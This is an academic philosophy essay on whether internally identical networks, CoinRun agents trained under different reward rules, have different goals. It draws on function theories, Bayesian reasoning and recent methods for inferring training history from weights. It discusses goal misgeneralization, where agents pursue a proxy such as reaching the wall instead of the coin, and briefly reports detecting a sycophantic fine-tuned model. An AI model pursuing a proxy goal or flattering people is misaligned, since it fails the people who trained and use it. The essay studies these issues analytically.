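Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, argues that the theory is wrong about which functions things have. People enjoy the nightingale's song and might feed the bird because of it, so under the theory, pleasing people would be one of the song's functions. The theory also implies that if someone's retina and optic nerve are both damaged, the retina loses its function, because in the closest worlds where it responds to light, the nerve is still damaged and the response doesn't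 help. By the same reasoning, damage to the neurons that turn a maze figure could remove the function of the neurons that detect signs.

Nanay's general defence is that which worlds count as close depends on what we are trying to explain. Artiga asks whose interests count. If everyone's do, a heart could have a function for one person and not for another. If only scientists' do, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain, because functions are the effects that scientists find especially interesting. He also raises what seems to me the most damaging objection here, that an account of what goals are would be circular if it included a theory of function that depends on somebody's explanatory goals.

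### The same network in different uses

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* favors deployment functions over functions from training. Deployment functions depend on what people actually use a network for, not on what it would do for them. They also allow part of a network to misrepresent.

Suppose that one company uses the exit-trained network to guide people out of buildings and another uses the sign-trained network to inspect emergency signs. The same neurons in each network respond to green signs. They help the evacuation company by carrying information about exits and the inspection company by carrying information about signs. When both networks are shown a green sign over a dead end, the evacuation company's neurons misrepresent the dead end as an exit, while the inspection company's neurons misrepresent nothing. If the companies swapped networks, the sign-trained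 network would misrepresent the dead end and the exit-trained network would not.

So on this view, internally identical twins can have different functions if people use them differently. The definition also makes function depend partly on history, because it counts what people design a system to do as well as what they deploy or use it for. If one engineer designed her network to find exits and another designed its twin to find signs, the twins may have different functions even when the same company now uses both for the same job. A strict current-structure account would have to drop design from the definition.

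With design left out, if the coin twins' owners both use them to collect coins, both agents fail when the coin moves.

### Correspondence now, success from training

Some philosophers combine present structure with history. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers accounts on which internal states represent things because the relations among the states match the relations among the things. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the cells form a kind of map.

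Such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must respond to the relations between its internal states, and its success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the relations between things outside it.

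A network's present structure can show whether its processing responds to relations between things, such as a country and its capital. Williams cites experiments by Merullo and colleagues on language models that name capital cities. At certain layers, the models seemed to add a particular list of numbers to their activity, which turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while a model was processing "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is clearly more complicated than adding one list, but the relation between a country and its capital does seem to affect what the models do.

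A network's current structure doesn't show what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is wrong if the task is to name the capital, but right if the task is to predict what people usually write. To settle what counts as success, Williams follows Shea in looking to the processes that stabilised the model's behaviour. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks fine-tuning can change what counts as success, so "Warsaw" might be a mistake for a fine-tuned model but not for one trained only to predict text.

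This argument applies to the coin twins if we extend it from representation to goals. Suppose each agent decides when to jump using an internal number that matches the figure's distance from the end wall. In the training levels, the number also matches the distance to the coin. Now somebody moves the coin so that it is 3 squares away and the wall is 8, and the number is 8. If success for the coin-rewarded agent meant reaching coins, its number represents the distance to the coin and is wrong by 5. Its twin's number represents the distance to the wall and is correct.

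Present structure still limits the possible verdicts. On this account, no reward rule could make a state represent the distance to the coin if nothing in either agent had matched that distance even during training. But structure alone isn't enough, so an untested random network would represent nothing, however useful its internal map. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* suggests a related compromise that keeps Cummins's method but adds a condition about the past.

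The weak point is the step from the reward rule to the conditions of success. The internal number matched both distances equally well throughout training, so neither match explains the agents' success better than the other. A mixed account can give the twins different contents only by appealing to the rules themselves. Like a purely history-based account, it then has to explain how two rules that always agreed could have stabilised different things.

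### The verdicts

The table assumes that the copy, student, merge and random networks all have exactly the exit-trained network's weights, that their owners want figures to reach exits, and that the coin twins' owners both want coins. "Structure alone" covers the accounts of Cummins, Dennett, and Biehl and Virgo. The two columns about users give functions, which need not be goals. The deployment column leaves out design. The last column extends Williams's account from language models to these cases.

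| Case | Structure alone | What would serve the user (Nanay) | Actual use (deployment functions) | Structure and training (Williams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Same as the exit-trained network | Reaching exits | Reaching exits | Exits, if the original's training counts |
| Ben's untested merge | Same as the exit-trained network | Reaching exits | Reaching exits, once Ben uses it for that | Perhaps signs and avoiding walls, if the parents' training counts |
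| Student | Same as the exit-trained network | Reaching exits | Reaching exits | Matching the teacher, or exits if the teacher's training counts |
| Random network, untested | Same as the exit-trained network | Reaching exits, even if nobody uses it yet | None until somebody uses it | None |
| Random network, kept for reaching exits | Same as the exit-trained network | Reaching exits | Reaching exits | Exits, if keeping it counts as stabilising what it does |
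| Coin twins | The same for both, and "go right" fits best | Fetching coins for both | Fetching coins for both | Coins for one and the end of the level for the other, if the two rules stabilised different things |

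## What depends on the verdict: prediction, fault and further training

People who disagree about the coin twins' goals can still agree about what the twins will do. In any level, both figures will jump at the same moments and run past the same coins. When we understand both networks completely, a verdict about their goals doesn't improve our predictions, so if it matters, it must matter for some other reason. In practice we rarely understand a network completely, and then knowing its training history can help us a good deal in predicting what it will do.

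### When twins act alike

Four things determine a network's output: its weights, its input, the software and machine that run it, and any random numbers used to choose among possible outputs. If all four match, twins give the same output. Someone who knew all four could predict that output without knowing the network's training history.

Matching all four is harder than it sounds. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one large language model the same request, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times. The model always picked the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so the answers should have been identical, but it produced 80 different ones. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

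The answers varied because the server processed each request in a batch with other people's requests. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The same weights had produced all 80 versions of the answer, so different answers from twins on a busy server don't show that their goals differ.

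### History as evidence, in numbers

An engineer who has the weights can test the network on levels of her choice, but she can't test every level it might be run on. A customer may not have the weights. Both have to estimate what the network will do, and its training history can help.

Suppose engineers trained one agent on levels with coins in varied places, and another on levels with the coin always at the end. An observer thinks the first agent seeks coins with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. People on either side of the philosophical dispute can use these estimates, because "seeks coins" here describes how an agent would behave in new levels. The figures are invented, but their order fits the finding in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with scattered coins can produce an agent that goes for them anywhere.

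Each agent now enters a level where somebody has moved the coin, and goes to it. Let the probability of this be 0.95 for an agent that seeks coins and 0.1 for one that doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives these new estimates:

First agent: (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.855 / 0.865 ≈ 0.99

Second agent: (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80

One test has narrowed the gap from 0.6 to about 0.19. If the second agent also went to the coin in a quite different level, the estimate for it would rise to about 0.97. Repeating the first level exactly would add no evidence, because a deterministic agent will do the same thing again.

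This works only if agents that don't seek coins rarely reach them. In *CoinRun*, the baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of test levels. If an agent that doesn't seek coins gets them that often, seeing the second agent get one raises the observer's estimate for it only from 0.3 to 0.42. A better test would put the coin where the agent has to turn back for it. Without such a test, the observer has to rely more on the training history.

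### One set of weights, two histories

Now suppose nobody has tested either agent, so the observer's estimates are still 0.9 and 0.3, and she learns that the two weight files are identical. Either both agents seek coins or neither does, so she needs a single estimate for both, based on both training histories.

If the match is a coincidence and her two estimates were independent, she can work out a new one. The probability that both seek coins was 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that neither does was 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The identical files rule out the mixed cases. If two coin-seeking agents are as likely to match by chance as two that don't seek coins, the new estimate is

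0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

for both. That assumption could easily be wrong. If a chance match is ten times as likely between agents that don't seek coins, the estimate is only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 0.28. But whatever the right figure is, it is the same for both agents.

If the estimate starts at 0.79, seeing one agent go to a moved coin raises it to 0.97 for both agents. Running the other agent in the same level adds no evidence, since it is bound to do the same. An observer who counted its success as a second result would reach 0.997, which is too high.

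With large networks, a match more probably means that somebody copied a file, in which case one of the two training records doesn't describe the training that produced these weights. The estimate for both agents should be 0.9 if the first record is the true one and 0.3 if the second is. An observer who thinks the two records equally likely to be true should estimate 0.6.

The coin twins are different because both of their records are true. Someone told only that one engineer rewarded coins and the other rewarded reaching the end might start with different estimates for each twin. But if she also knows that the two rules gave the same reward every time, her estimates should be equal even before she compares any files.

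A philosopher with a history-based account doesn't have to combine the histories in this way to decide what each twin's goal is. She may be certain that the coin is one twin's goal and not the other's, but she has to make the same predictions about both. For this pair, she can't say that the twin with the goal would go to a moved coin with probability 0.95 and the twin without it with probability 0.1. Her verdict about their goals no longer helps her predict anything, so it needs some other use, and the obvious candidate is deciding when a network has made a mistake.

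### Whose mistake it is

When both twins run past a coin in the middle of a level and reach the end, they have pressed the same buttons at the same times. Yet by the reward rule used to train each one, the twin rewarded for getting the coin has failed and the twin rewarded for reaching the end has succeeded.

Failures of capability count the same for both twins. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end, from goal misgeneralization. If the twins fall into the same pit, both have failed under either rule, and if they reach a coin at the end of the level, both have succeeded. The verdict can change whether a twin has failed only on levels where the two rules disagree, and the twins met no such levels in training.

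Whether behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the trainers intended. Langosco and colleagues count a maze agent's behaviour as misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". If its trainers had wanted it to collect gems, the same behaviour would have been a success.

We can describe much of the difference between the coin twins without deciding what their goals are. The first engineer wanted the agent to get the coin, and it didn't, so it would have earned nothing under her reward rule. That is enough reason for her to change the training levels, and for a customer to complain if she promised an agent that collects coins. None of this is true of the second engineer. Only the claim that the coin-rewarded network has failed by a standard of its own depends on a theory of goals.

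With people we often have grounds for that further claim. Suppose two archers hit the left-hand target with identical shots, but one was aiming at the right-hand target. She missed, even if nobody had told her what to aim at. The archers differed in what they intended as they shot, and one of them will be disappointed, but the twins don't differ in any such way. An agent in the *CoinRun* tests ended up with the coin in view behind it, jumping against the right-hand wall. If its goal was to get to the wall, it had succeeded and the jumping was pointless, but if its goal was the coin, it was still failing. An identical agent trained under the other rule would have jumped in the same way.

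A defender of history-based accounts can reply that a failing heart isn't disappointed either, but it still fails at its function. A heart has no goals, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the standard is the network's own goal.

Her case is stronger when the rules conflicted during training. Suppose an engineer scatters some of the coins and trains an agent that at first runs past them. The agent gets less reward each time it misses a coin, and the training program changes its weights in response. The difference between getting the coin and reaching the end has then helped shape the agent, so it is reasonable to say that the standard belongs to the agent as well as to the engineer. The coin twins had no such training, so the difference in fault between them seems to me to lie with their makers.

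### When training resumes

An engineer may want to train one of the twins further, and then the weights no longer tell her everything she needs to know. Many training programs use momentum, which means that they store a velocity for each weight and keep moving the weight in the direction it was already going. In one common version,

*v*(new) = 0.9 *v*(old) − slope

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + 0.1 *v*(new)

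where *v* is the velocity, 0.9 is the momentum and 0.1 is the step size.

Take two copies of the one-weight network, both with a weight of 0.96. One training run has been raising the weight and has a stored velocity of +0.5. The other has been lowering it and has a stored velocity of −0.5. The next example in both runs is the input 0 with the right answer 0. The network gets this right whatever its weight is, so the slope is 0. The weights move anyway:

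0.96 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.005

0.96 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.915

If the programs keep training on this example, each change in the weights is a tenth smaller than the last, and the weights approach 1.41 and 0.51. The two networks started with identical weights and received identical further training, but their weights now differ.

Their histories made the difference, but only through the velocities, two numbers that the programs still store. If someone swapped the velocities, each network's weight would change as the other's would have, and if someone set both velocities to 0, both weights would stay at 0.96. Similarly, two cars at the same point on a road may be travelling in opposite directions. What the drivers did earlier can explain this difference, but it is a difference in the cars' current velocities.

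The difference is therefore in the present structure of the network and the training program together, not just the network. The full state of a training run also includes its place in the data, its step size and the state of its random number generator. If we know that full state and the data still to come, knowing the run's history doesn't improve our predictions of how training will go, just as it didn't improve our predictions of what the twins would do.

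A current-structure account could count the training program as part of the system, but it would still be odd to say that the two velocities give the networks different goals. The velocities determine how the weights will change, but they don't affect what either network does before the next training step. Similarly, a person who is about to change her mind keeps her current goals until she does.

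The coin twins don't have even this difference, because all their slopes matched and so their velocities match too. If their engineers resume training on levels with coins in the middle, the twins will start to diverge after the first attempt that the two rules score differently, because their new rewards will differ. If the engineers swapped agents beforehand, each agent would develop exactly as the other would have.

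### Recovering history from a finished model

Most people who download a model don't get any of this stored state. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that for most released models only the final weights and the base model are available. Outsiders have to learn anything else about the training from the weights, the outputs or the developer's account. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that some kinds of history are much easier to recover than others.

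The easiest part of a model's history to check is lineage, meaning whether it descends from another model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that separately trained networks have unrelated neuron orders. They match each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other. If the models are unrelated, the matches should fall in random order, but if one descends from the other, each neuron tends to match the one in the same position. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, the tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs.

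"Related" here means that the models share random starting weights. Two models trained on the same data from different seeds count as independent, and so does a student distilled from another model's outputs, even though the teacher may have strongly influenced its behaviour. Ada's and Ben's networks match by coincidence, so the test would find overwhelming evidence of a shared origin that they don't have.

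Lineage can also show up in a model's outputs. The tester in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends two models the same prompts, counts how often they give the same next token, and checks whether this happens significantly more often than it does with unrelated models of a similar kind.

Models carry traces of the order in which they saw their training data, because they tend to remember later examples better. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether over 40 models fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families assigned higher probability to examples the base model had seen later in training. In all but six cases, the link between order and probability was so strong that an unrelated model would show it by chance no more than about once in 100 million tries. But the method needs the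 developer's training data in its original order, so it can confirm an existing record but not reconstruct a missing one.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found similar traces inside a model. They taught Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, facts about 16,000 people under invented names, in six stages. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could then distinguish first-stage names from last-stage names with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train it. After 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers trained the model on one stage's data again, the activity for those names moved to the "most recent" position, so the trace is not simply a record of when they first trained the model on a name.

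Recovering the data itself is harder. Huang and colleagues tried to estimate only its proportions. They fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 40 mixtures from each of four collections of text, such as news stories on four topics. At points on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights, they measured how strongly sample texts on each topic would push the weights towards the fine-tuned end. They used these measurements to estimate each topic's share of the training data. At best, the average error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for always guessing equal shares. So if 40% of the stories were about sport, an estimate for BERT would typically be out by about 5 percentage points. The method also needs labelled samples from the same source as the training data.

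Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for texts that could replace a model's unknown training data. They took a model fine-tuned to sort news stories and used it to label Wikipedia passages. They then picked 1,000 passages whose combined gradients pointed from the base weights towards the fine-tuned ones. A model trained on these passages sorted 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 65% for one trained on random passages and 88% for the expert model used as the benchmark. None of the passages needed to come from the original training data. The method finds a training history that could have produced much of the same ability, but the actual history may have been quite different.

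The most recent of these studies, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as text and asked what they had been trained to do. Claude recognised all 10 untrained networks. With networks that play Atari games, it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts without a list of candidates, but it never recognised Ms. Pac-Man. Many of its answers relied on remembering where these games store information such as the ball's position.

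Claude did much worse when Kundu asked what language a network's training text was in. The networks had learned from English, Japanese in Roman letters, or Python code, and Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so it was right 5 times. In the Python case, it had measured a vocabulary of about the right size for code, then explained the evidence away. Kundu was repeating an earlier study by Takehi and colleagues, in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, reportedly got a similar question right in all six attempts, so the failure may not be general.

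Claude was better at finding the structure a network has now. In all 15 of the same attempts, it found the component that copies repeated text. In another experiment, it used only the weights and the vocabulary to identify the more sycophantic of two fine-tuned models, and it was right in 6 out of 6 attempts. That experiment covered only three pairs of models, but a model's tendency to flatter people is more closely related to its goals than the language it learned from is.

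### Relying on a developer's account

None of these methods recovers the reward rule, which is the part of the training history that differs between the coin twins. The closest they come is identifying the game, which could mislead. Someone who learned from the weights that an agent plays CoinRun would naturally assume it was rewarded for reaching the coin, as agents normally are in that game, but that would be true of only one twin. Better methods wouldn't help, because the twins' weights are identical.

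Outsiders therefore usually depend on the developer to tell them the reward rule. The first engineer could truthfully say that she rewarded her agent only for reaching coins, and a customer could easily conclude that it seeks coins. But the customer also needs to know where the coins were during training. A useful account of training describes the range of situations as well as the reward, especially any situations in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a likely substitute earned different rewards.

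The account may also be false, and an observer can allow for that. Suppose a developer says that the training levels had coins in varied places. The observer thinks there is a 0.8 chance that this is true. If it is, she gives the agent a 0.9 chance of seeking coins, and if the coins were really always at the end, she gives it 0.3. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

She then moves a coin, and the agent ignores it. Using the same probabilities as before, the chance of this is 0.135 if the developer's account is true and 0.645 if it is false. Her estimate that the agent seeks coins falls from 0.78 to about 0.16, and her confidence in the account falls from 0.8 to about 0.46.
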